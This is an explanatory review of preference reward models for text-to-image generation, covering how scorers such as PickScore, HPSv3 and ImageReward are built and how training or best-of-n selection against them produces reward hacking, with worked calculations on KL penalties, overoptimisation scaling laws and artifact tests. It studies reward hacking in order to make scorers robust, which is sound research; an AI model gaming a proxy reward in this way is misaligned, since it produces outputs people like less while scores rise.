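# Reward models for text-to-image generation: how preference scores are exploited and what could make them robust

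## How image preference scores are built and used

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. Asking people which images are good is slow and expensive, so developers pair the image model with a second neural network, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an image and returns one number meant to predict how much people would like the image for that prompt. Papers also call the reward model a preference score or a scorer. Developers use its numbers to compare image models, clean training data, choose the best of several images, and train image models to produce images that score higher.

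The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true preference, meaning what people would actually choose. The two differ on some images, and training an image model to raise the score can lead it to produce those images, so that the score rises while people like the results less. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. How much of it to expect depends on what the scorer was built from and how directly the training procedure optimises the score.

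### From noise to picture

Most of the image models in this literature are diffusion models or flow models. In diffusion training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a clean training image x₀ over T steps until the result, x_T, is close to pure noise (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). A neural network learns to reverse this process. Given a noisy image and the prompt, it predicts the slightly cleaner image one step back or, equivalently, the noise to remove. To generate a new image, the program starts with random noise and applies the network repeatedly until a clean image remains, using the prompt at every step to steer the result. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of this research, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

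Flow models connect the same two endpoints by a more direct route. In rectified flow, which *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) sets out, training blends a real image x₀ with noise x₁ in the proportion x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Generation starts at the noise end and travels back in small steps. The usual solver, as *OP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, multiplies the predicted velocity by the step size, moves the image by that much, and repeats. Nothing in this is random after the first draw, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. (Reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from, so this turns out to be a nuisance.)

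Neither kind of training measures whether people like the resulting images. The network learns to imitate a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, and it can do that well while still drawing five dogs when the prompt asks for four, or producing artifacts (visible structural faults such as a duplicated limb or a warped object). Researchers introduced preference scores to estimate how much people would like an image.

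### Fitting a score to people's choices

The raw material is usually a choice. A person looks at two images, A and B, made from the same prompt, and picks one. The scorer assigns each image a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/1.45, or 69%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked A, the penalty is 0.37, and the update raises r(A) and lowers r(B) in proportion to 0.31, the probability that the scorer gave to B. If the person picked B, the penalty is 1.17, and the update lowers r(A) and raises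 r(B) in proportion to 0.69. When 69 people in 100 pick A, these updates cancel and the scores don't change. The fitted difference therefore estimates the log-odds that people pick A over B.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Since both images in a pair share a prompt, the choices never directly determine how a good image of a castle should score relative to a good image of a cat. The formula also uses a single scale for all annotators. If half of them love a saturated image and half dislike it, the fitted difference will be near zero, as it would be if no one had a preference.

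OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), was an early use of the method in this field. It fitted a simple linear scorer to 15,000 comparisons to predict which of two images people would prefer. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead had people label about 27,000 individual images "good" or "bad" for prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", and fitted a network to the labels by squared error. A yes-or-no label is enough for prompts that simple, but researchers moved to comparisons to measure taste.

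### The main scorers

Nearly every scorer starts from a backbone, a network already trained to relate images to text. The most common backbone in early work is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to produce similar output vectors, or embeddings, when a caption fits an image.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the oldest scorer still in wide use, and the crudest. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) fitted a linear model to CLIP image embeddings to predict how people would rate their liking for an image from 1 to 10. The model does not take the prompt as input. The ratings covered 176,000 samples of AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. Larger networks had slightly lower error, but Schuhmann chose the linear model because its ranking of web images looked best to the team.

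The scorers released in 2023 gave the field its present form by introducing large sets of paired choices and taking the prompt into account. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of the resulting examples, from 4,375 users, to make PickScore. Its loss is algebraically equivalent to Bradley–Terry, with a tie counting as half a vote for each image. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same size to make HPSv2, but paid 57 contract workers for the judgements. The workers made 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images, which came from nine image models and a set of real photographs. Wu, Hao and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove style words from users' prompts, because about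 15% of the prompts in their main source named one popular fantasy illustrator.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a different backbone, BLIP, and combined image and text features through cross-attention, so the prompt can affect how the network processes the image before it produces a score. Annotators first rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt. The rankings gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The network overfitted quickly, so the team had to freeze part of it.

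Newer scorers are built on vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds a small scoring head to Qwen2-VL-7B and trains the model on 1.17 million comparisons, including images from recent generators and high-quality photographs. The scorer outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, so training can treat some human choices as unreliable. Much of the gain comes from the underlying model. With the same training data, a CLIP version reached 63.5% accuracy on the new test set and the Qwen version reached 76.9%.

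UnifiedReward replaces the Bradley–Terry fit with text generation. The model writes either a score or a sentence naming the better image, and is trained only to reproduce the correct words. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision, and later Qwen2.5-VL, on about 236,000 image and video samples. On one benchmark of human choices between generated images, excluding ties, UnifiedReward agreed with people 70.9% of the time, compared with 68.4% for HPSv2 and 67.2% for PickScore. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version reached 79.0%.

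### How often scorers and people agree

A scorer's accuracy is the share of human choices it predicts correctly. Ma and colleagues compared the main scorers on four test sets. The last row of the table shows how often people agreed with each other on the test sets where Xu and colleagues, Kirstain and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues measured this.

| Accuracy, % | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
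|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference data | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person against another | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 | not given |

Claims in several papers that the scorers are about as good as people need some qualification. In the Pick-a-Pic test, the "human experts" were friends and colleagues of the research team, guessing what a stranger had chosen without knowing what the stranger had in mind. The test's measure also gives half a point when only one side calls a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8. Wu and colleagues tuned HPSv2's training settings for accuracy on their own test set, which inflates its reported accuracy of 83.3%. Even so, a single person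 did slightly better on that set, matching the averaged ranking of several people 85.0% of the time.

Agreement also depends heavily on how different the two images are. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing images from two neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93.1% when one image came from the newer version and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model. A scorer's high accuracy may therefore mostly reflect easy pairs. Optimisation produces hard pairs, in which both images are decent and the scorer has to rank them.

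The LAION predictor, in the second row of the table, scores images without using the prompt, yet its accuracy on the HPSv2 test is within two points of the agreement between two people. Plain CLIP, which measures only how well image and prompt match, scores 65.1. The annotators evidently preferred images in large part for their general attractiveness. Kirstain and colleagues noticed a similar bias in PickScore, which often ranks the better-looking image first even when it is less faithful to the prompt.

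### Scores for matching the prompt

Other scorers measure whether the image contains what the prompt requested, not whether people like it. CLIP similarity was the standard measure for years, but CLIP treats text much like a bag of words and can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) proposed VQAScore, which uses no preference data, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. It inserts the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", gives the question and the image to a visual question-answering model, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

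Other methods break the prompt into parts. TIFA, which Lin and colleagues compare with their own system, has a language model write several short questions about the prompt and reports the share that a question-answering model answers correctly. VPEval has ChatGPT call specialist tools, such as object detectors, which locate named things in a picture. A detector can clearly establish whether a picture contains four dogs, but not whether the dogs look right.

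In 2026 both old and new scorers are in use. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, trained image models with PickScore, with HPSv3, and with a checklist of yes/no questions that a vision-language model answers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits rewards for 631 individual users to the choices that Kirstain and colleagues collected. *DEPICT* (2026), a new prompt-matching score, includes VQAScore's question as one of its terms. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, describe the LAION predictor as a common choice both for filtering training data and for evaluating generated images.

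### What people do with the scores

The uses differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a procedure searches for high scores, and in the access they need. Some need only the score, while others need the scorer's weights to compute its gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each pixel would move the score.

Ranking image models puts the least optimization pressure on a preference score. A team generates images for a fixed list of prompts and compares the models' average scores. Wu and colleagues use 3,200 prompts in four styles; Ma and colleagues use 12,000. Average scores are more reliable than comparisons of single pairs because errors on individual images partly cancel. Across 11 image models, HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP. Ranking needs only the scores,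 and the pressure stays low as long as nobody uses the ranking to choose the next version of a model.

Filtering data also requires only one score per image. Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion web images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained on those. Only 625,000, roughly one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or higher, so filtering with a strict threshold is already a fairly severe search for high-scoring images. Filtering can also pass one scorer's errors on to another. When Ma and colleagues assembled the training data for the scorer HPSv3, they kept the photographs in the top 10% of each category by aesthetic score.

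Best-of-n sampling searches for a high-scoring image at the time of use. The image model makes n pictures for one prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues showed the best of 64. Kirstain and colleagues varied both the starting noise and the wording around the prompt, and human raters preferred PickScore's top image to the image model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The procedure needs only the n scores, and it can return only images that the unmodified model could have produced.

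*ReNO* (2024) optimises the starting noise for image models that turn noise into a picture in a single step. It scores the picture, follows the gradient back through the image model to the noise, adjusts the noise, and repeats this 10 to 50 times, which takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. The image model's weights don't change, but the optimised noise is no longer a random draw, and the method needs the scorer's gradient as well as its output.

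### Training the image model on the score

The remaining uses change the image model itself, so they affect every picture it generates afterward. Lee and colleagues used a mild version, training the model on its own samples and weighting each by its score. Most later work uses one of two stronger methods.

Policy-gradient training needs only the scores. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced it for diffusion models under the name DDPO, by treating denoising as a chain of decisions. The situation at each point is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the decision is which slightly cleaner image comes next; the reward arrives once, when the picture is complete. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the direction of the update as the average, over sampled pictures, of

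Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x₀, c)

where c is the prompt and p is the probability that the image model gave to each step it took. Every step that led to a high-scoring picture becomes more likely, in proportion to the score. The reward r appears only as a multiplier, so any scorer will do, including an object detector or a chatbot's yes or no.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied this to flow models in 2025. Ordinary flow sampling is deterministic, so it has no step probabilities to adjust and no variation to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaces the deterministic equation with a random one that adds a little noise at each step but keeps the distribution of images the same. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same change in DanceGRPO.

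GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the image model draws a group of G pictures, and the raw scores r₁ to r_G become advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four pictures with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last picture's steps more likely and the first one's less. Now take scores of 0.398, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.402. The advantages come out the same. Dividing by the group's spread turns a trivial difference, possibly pure scorer error, into a full-strength training signal. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which blunts this only when the spread is tiny.)

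Two safeguards normally limit how much the method changes the image model. Clipping stops an update from improving the training objective once a step's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the pictures were generated. A KL penalty grows as the image model moves away from the reference model, a copy of it from before reward training.

Reward backpropagation trains the image model directly on the scorer's gradient instead of by trial and error. Xu and colleagues' version, ReFL, relies on a pattern in ImageReward's scores: over 40 denoising steps, they are largely uninformative before step 15 but generally separate good pictures from bad after step 30. ReFL runs the image model to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished picture from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that prediction to the model's weights. Always using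 the final step made training unstable. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues also included the image model's original training loss. Two later methods, DRaFT and AlignProp, carry the gradient further back through the sampling chain, either all the way or for a limited number of steps.

A policy-gradient update uses one number per image, its score. Backpropagating the score through a 512-by-512 colour image produces 786,432 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each gives the direction in which to change that value to raise the score, whether or not a person would notice the change. Backpropagation is therefore the fastest of these methods at raising a score, although a long policy-gradient run may well end up further from the reference model than a short run of ReFL. Researchers can usually compute these gradients because the weights of PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are public.

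## Why maximising an imperfect score selects its errors

A preference score equals the true preference plus an error. A procedure that searches for high scores therefore finds some images because people would like them and others because the scorer overrates them. In the simplest case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out, the error is noise unrelated to quality and both follow bell curves. The expected true gain is then the gain in score multiplied by

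Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If image quality and scoring error have equal variances, an image that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better, and the other point is error. A higher score still means a better image on average, no matter how extensively we search for high scores. Reward hacking requires errors that give the highest scores to images people dislike.

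### When a score counts as hackable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reward hackable if it meets two conditions. Over the outputs of the reference model, it must correlate positively with the true reward. And some model that is optimal for the proxy must do worse on the true reward than the reference model does:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

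Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and J(π, R) is the average reward that model π earns under R. The correlation condition excludes scores that were never reasonable proxies. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under normal driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

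Maximising a score can lower the true value of a model's images even when the two are highly correlated. Suppose 49.5% of a reference model's images are attractive, with a true value of 1.2, and 49.5% are plain, with a true value of 0.8. The remaining 1% have a flaw, such as a person with a third arm, and are worth 0. A scorer gives the attractive and plain images their true values but gives the flawed ones 1.5. Over the reference model's output, the correlation between score and true value is 0.76. Yet a model that maximises the score produces only flawed images, so the average true value falls from 0.99 to 0.

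An earlier definition is much stricter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not either policy is optimal. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means an image model.) Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may also choose at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. No learned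 scorer meets that standard, so the label can't separate good scorers from bad ones. They also note that a proxy being hackable does not guarantee that training will find the bad policy.

If a training run raises the score but people like the new images exactly as much as the old ones, it isn't hacking under either definition. Laidlaw and colleagues require the true reward to fall below the reference model's, and Skalse and colleagues explicitly allow one reward to rise while the other stays level. That seems right, since the training wasted effort but left the images no worse overall. However, overall quality can also end up unchanged when a run improves the images for half the prompts and damages those for the other half. It can also rise during training and then fall back to its starting level, in which case stopping halfway would have given a better model.

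### What a KL penalty does to a rare flaw

Hardly anyone maximises a score without restraint, and the usual restraint is the KL penalty. For a single prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the reference model produces image x, q(x) the probability under the trained model, and r(x) the proxy reward. Training tries to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

E_q is the average over the trained model's images, and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. Now define a third distribution,

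p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this reads r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r(x) in the objective, and the terms in p cancel, leaving

β log Z − β · KL(q‖p*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best possible trained model is therefore p*, called the tilted distribution, which is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. It depends on the proxy and the reference model but not on the true preference, so the penalty doesn't separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones.

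In the first calculation, all good images score 1.0, while flawed images still score 1.5 and start at odds of 1 to 99. The tilt multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5, the factor is 2.7 and the flawed share of the output rises to 2.7%. At β = 0.25, the factor is 7.4 and the share is 6.9%. At β = 0.1, the factor is 148, which makes the odds 148 to 99 and the share 60%.

If the good images again score 0.8 or 1.2, the attractive ones limit how often the flawed ones are selected for a while. The last three columns of the table show this case.

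| β | Flawed share, good images all at 1.0 | Flawed share, good images at 0.8 or 1.2 | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 6.9% | 5.3% | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 28% | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 89% | 1.47 | 0.13 |

The average score rises all the way down the column, giving no sign that the true value first rises and then collapses. Early on, most of the extra probability goes to attractive images. Later, replacing plain images with attractive ones can raise the score only a little further, and flawed images come to dominate.

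Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how far such training can safely go. With r now standing for the correlation between proxy and true reward, and each gain measured in standard deviations over the reference model's output,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The χ² term is the average of q(x)/p(x) − 1 over the trained model's images, so it grows quickly when training favours images the reference model rarely made. In the table's example, at β = 0.25, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.37. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.67, and the actual loss is 0.62.

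On this basis, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. Their language-model test used a large scorer as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.4, and training scored 9.2 without a penalty, 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty. Having a penalty clearly mattered, but the difference between the two kinds was smaller than the variation between repeated KL runs.

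A penalty also constrains the model less if training periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, as some methods do. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tilts then multiply, so K rounds at a given β, each trained to its optimum, produce the same distribution as one round at β/K. Five rounds at the mild setting of 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.1, and in the simple version of the example they raise the flawed share from 2.7% to 60%. To counter this, the paper adds a second penalty tied to the original model.

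### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling has no β. In the example, it returns a flawed image whenever the n samples include one, because flawed images always have the top score. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 samples and 63% for 100. Across flawed, attractive and plain images, the average true value of the returned image rises from 0.99 for a single draw to 1.08 for the best of 10, then falls to 0.44 for the best of 100.

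In best-of-n selection, the size of the scorer's error makes no difference once the flawed image scores highest. A flawed image at 1.21 beats an attractive one at 1.2, as it would at 1.5, whereas under a KL penalty so small an error would barely matter. The rarity of the flaw, however, affects best-of-n much more than it affects the KL-penalised optimum. For flawed images to make up half the selected output, best-of-n needs 69 samples if the flaw occurs once in 100 images, and about 693,000 if it occurs once in a million. The tilted distribution, with flawed images at 1.5 and good ones at 1.0, reaches the same half at β = 0.109 for the common flaw and β = 0.036 for the rare one, a threefold change. Large errors on images that the reference model almost never makes are therefore mainly a danger of training. Even then, training may not reach the optimum, because policy-gradient methods learn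 only from images the model samples.

### Old scorers, new images

This section has so far treated the scorer's errors as fixed. In practice they change with the images, because developers train a scorer on images from the generators available at the time, and it has to extrapolate to other images. If the more saturated image usually won in the training pairs, the scorer may learn that more saturation is better, but it can't learn from those pairs how much is too much. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with the length of written answers. Longer answers are better within the training data, but past some point they no longer are.

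Both new generators and reward training can push images out of the scorer's range. *HPSv3++* (2026) examines both effects by measuring how widely HPSv3's scores vary among images made for one prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which HPSv3's training data covered, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, a newer generator missing from that data. Further training on people's choices between Qwen-Image pictures raised the Qwen-Image figure to 5.63. During reward training, the spread of HPSv3's scores shrank from 1.07 to 0.82.

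A shrinking spread of scores is weak evidence by itself, because images also grow more alike during reward training and should then get closer scores. The shrinkage does matter for group-relative training, which magnifies small differences. Accuracy is more direct evidence. On new pairs from Qwen-Image, HPSv3 picked the image that people judged more faithful to the prompt 73.3% of the time, and the updated scorer did so 88.1% of the time. HPSv3's true accuracy may be lower than 73.3%, because the team had discarded pairs on which both HPSv3 and a chatbot disagreed with the human label.

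*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) fits a scorer to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 models, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. Votes this recent mean that the scorer's training images start out close to the ones it has to judge, but reward training moves the image model's outputs away from any fixed set of training images, however recent.

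### The rise and fall, measured

The best-known measurement of over-optimisation, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, concerns text. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a language-model scorer with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n with n up to 60,000 or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

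The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues had settled on this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they reached a higher gold score and lost it more slowly. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to distribution shift, which is an interpretation and not something the experiment isolated.

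Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings. The larger limitation is that the gold model is a scorer of the same family as the proxies, so any mistake they all share counts as correct.

Later work kept the design and extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons limits the result. In their model, where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the true gain can't exceed

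σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm of 2pM, moving further from the reference model can't raise this ceiling. More comparisons raise it, but very slowly. If 2pM is 1,000, doubling the ceiling means increasing 2pM to about 10¹², which takes a billion times as many comparisons.

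Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best achievable gold score well, though in several settings plain log M fitted about equally well. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for images, since training a scorer on one three-armed figure may help it judge others. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human judges or by training a model.

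### Whether practical methods reach the optimum

The tilted distribution maximises the training objective, but real software may produce a different distribution. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) examines this for reward guidance, which leaves the image model's weights unchanged and uses the score to steer each picture as it forms. Exact guidance would require averaging exp(r/β), at every step, over all the finished pictures that the current noisy one could become. No one can compute that average for a real image model, so programs estimate it from k guesses at the finished picture, and k is often small.

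Dandapanthula and Boffi solve one-guess guidance (k = 1) exactly for a bell-shaped distribution and a reward that falls off with squared distance from a target. When the distribution's variance equals β, the true tilt moves the average two-thirds of the way to the target and leaves 33% of the variance. One-guess guidance moves the average 108% of the way and leaves 14% of the variance. The output is too extreme and too uniform even though the reward is a smooth curve with no errors. Extra guesses help little, because the result with k guesses differs from the one-guess result by at most a constant times √(log k).

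The estimate also fails in the opposite direction when the images fall into separate clusters. Suppose two clusters are equally common and the reward is constant within each, but lower by R in one of them. Exact tilting picks the better cluster with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), or 95% when R is three times β. Guidance with any finite number of guesses picks it half the time, because a constant reward has no gradient to follow. Choosing the best of n guided images raises this probability to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Best-of-n therefore favours the better cluster, but the probability approaches 1 as n grows even when R is small.

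Dandapanthula and Boffi saw similar behaviour in the image model FLUX.1 when they guided it with ImageReward. A prompt for an archaeologist brushing old paper produced a picture without a brush, and a prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground produced one without the split. Weakening the guidance early in the process, on a schedule taken from the bell-curve case, restored the brush and the split without extra computation. These are single pictures, and the exact results cover only simple distributions, but they suggest that some damage people blame on the scorer comes from the optimiser. Correcting the optimiser leads only to the tilted distribution, which is still 60% flawed in the simple example at β = 0.1.

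Methods that change the model's weights can also miss the tilted distribution. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) discusses a training method that reaches it if sampling follows a particular noise schedule that makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that with other schedules, the training optimum has an extra factor that depends on the starting noise. This bias is largest for ordinary flow sampling, where the starting noise fixes the whole picture.

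*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) shows that sampling from the tilt is feasible when the reward is a linear function of the image, but intractable in the worst case for some quadratic rewards that curve downward along just one direction. According to *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), even approximate sampling is intractable in these cases, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve problems that computer scientists widely believe they can't. Worst-case proofs are weak evidence about any particular image model. But a neural scorer is far more complicated than a quadratic and may also have sharp local peaks, so there is no general reason to expect training to reach the tilt.

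### The numbers theory needs

Every calculation here used invented figures, with flawed images making up 1% of the output and the scorer overrating them enough to rank them highest. Given such figures, the theory predicts the share of flawed images at each β or n. But we can't use the tilting formula or the definition of a hackable proxy to work out whether PickScore overrates extra limbs or oversaturated skies, by how much, or how often a given image model produces them.

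A scorer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. The scorer in the example misorders only 2% of random image pairs, far fewer than any real preference scorer does, yet a model that maximises its score produces only flawed images. Finding the errors requires testing the scorer on images chosen to trigger them.

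## What tests on fixed image pairs show

To measure a scorer's accuracy, researchers score many pairs of images, each pair made for one prompt, and count how often the image that people prefer gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test doesn't involve training an image model or searching for images with high scores, so any errors come from the scorer, not a training method. What the accuracy means depends heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs.

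### Clean images against faulty ones

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models score images without artifacts above images with them. They collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, such as "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", and people had judged only one of them free of artifacts. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

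They tested eight existing scorers, including four less familiar ones. MANIQA and DeQA rate general image quality, Grounding DINO detects objects, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt.

| Scorer | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy, % | Correct when not tied, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 | 78 |
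| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 | 78 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 | 74 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 | 53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 | 51 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 | 42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40 | 40 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would land within about 7 points of 50% in 95% of tests (1.96 × √(0.25/202) = 0.069). HPSv2 and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test gives no sign that they favour clean images. ImageReward and UnifiedReward are clearly above it. The LAION predictor and MANIQA are below it, so they tended to score the faulty image higher. The evidence against the LAION predictor is weaker, because guessing would land that far from 50% about 2% of the time, and one such result among eight scorers would not be very surprising.

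The 7-point margin is too wide for scorers that often tie, because a tie always adds exactly half a point and so adds no noise. For Grounding DINO and ORM the margin is about 4 points, so both results differ from chance. These two scorers gave both images the same score more than 70% of the time, but when the scores differed, they usually scored the clean image higher. The many ties make sense for programs that check content, since they can still detect a handbag when it is warped. In training, a tie would give the clean image no advantage, but a scorer that ranks faulty images higher would reward the fault.

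The test doesn't show why HPSv2 fails. For one handbag pair, it gave the faulty image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227, but the two images in a pair can also differ in colour, lighting and composition. HPSv2 may not detect the fault, or it may detect it and give more weight to something else. The labels also record which image had artifacts, not which one people liked better, and people may prefer a prettier picture despite a small flaw. Whatever the reason, training an image model on HPSv2 would do little to discourage artifacts, and Hong and colleagues' own training runs did produce them.

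The same paper introduces a ninth scorer, ArtifactReward, which asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. It got 161 pairs right and 39 wrong, and tied on 2, for an accuracy of 80%. But Hong and colleagues had tuned the wording of the question on about 200 clean and faulty examples, and neither the paper nor its supplement says that these were kept separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlap, ArtifactReward was partly tested on examples used to tune it, which would inflate its accuracy. The inflation may be small, because tuning a few sentences leaves much less room for memorising than fitting a network's weights, but the comparison with ImageReward's 68% still isn't fair.

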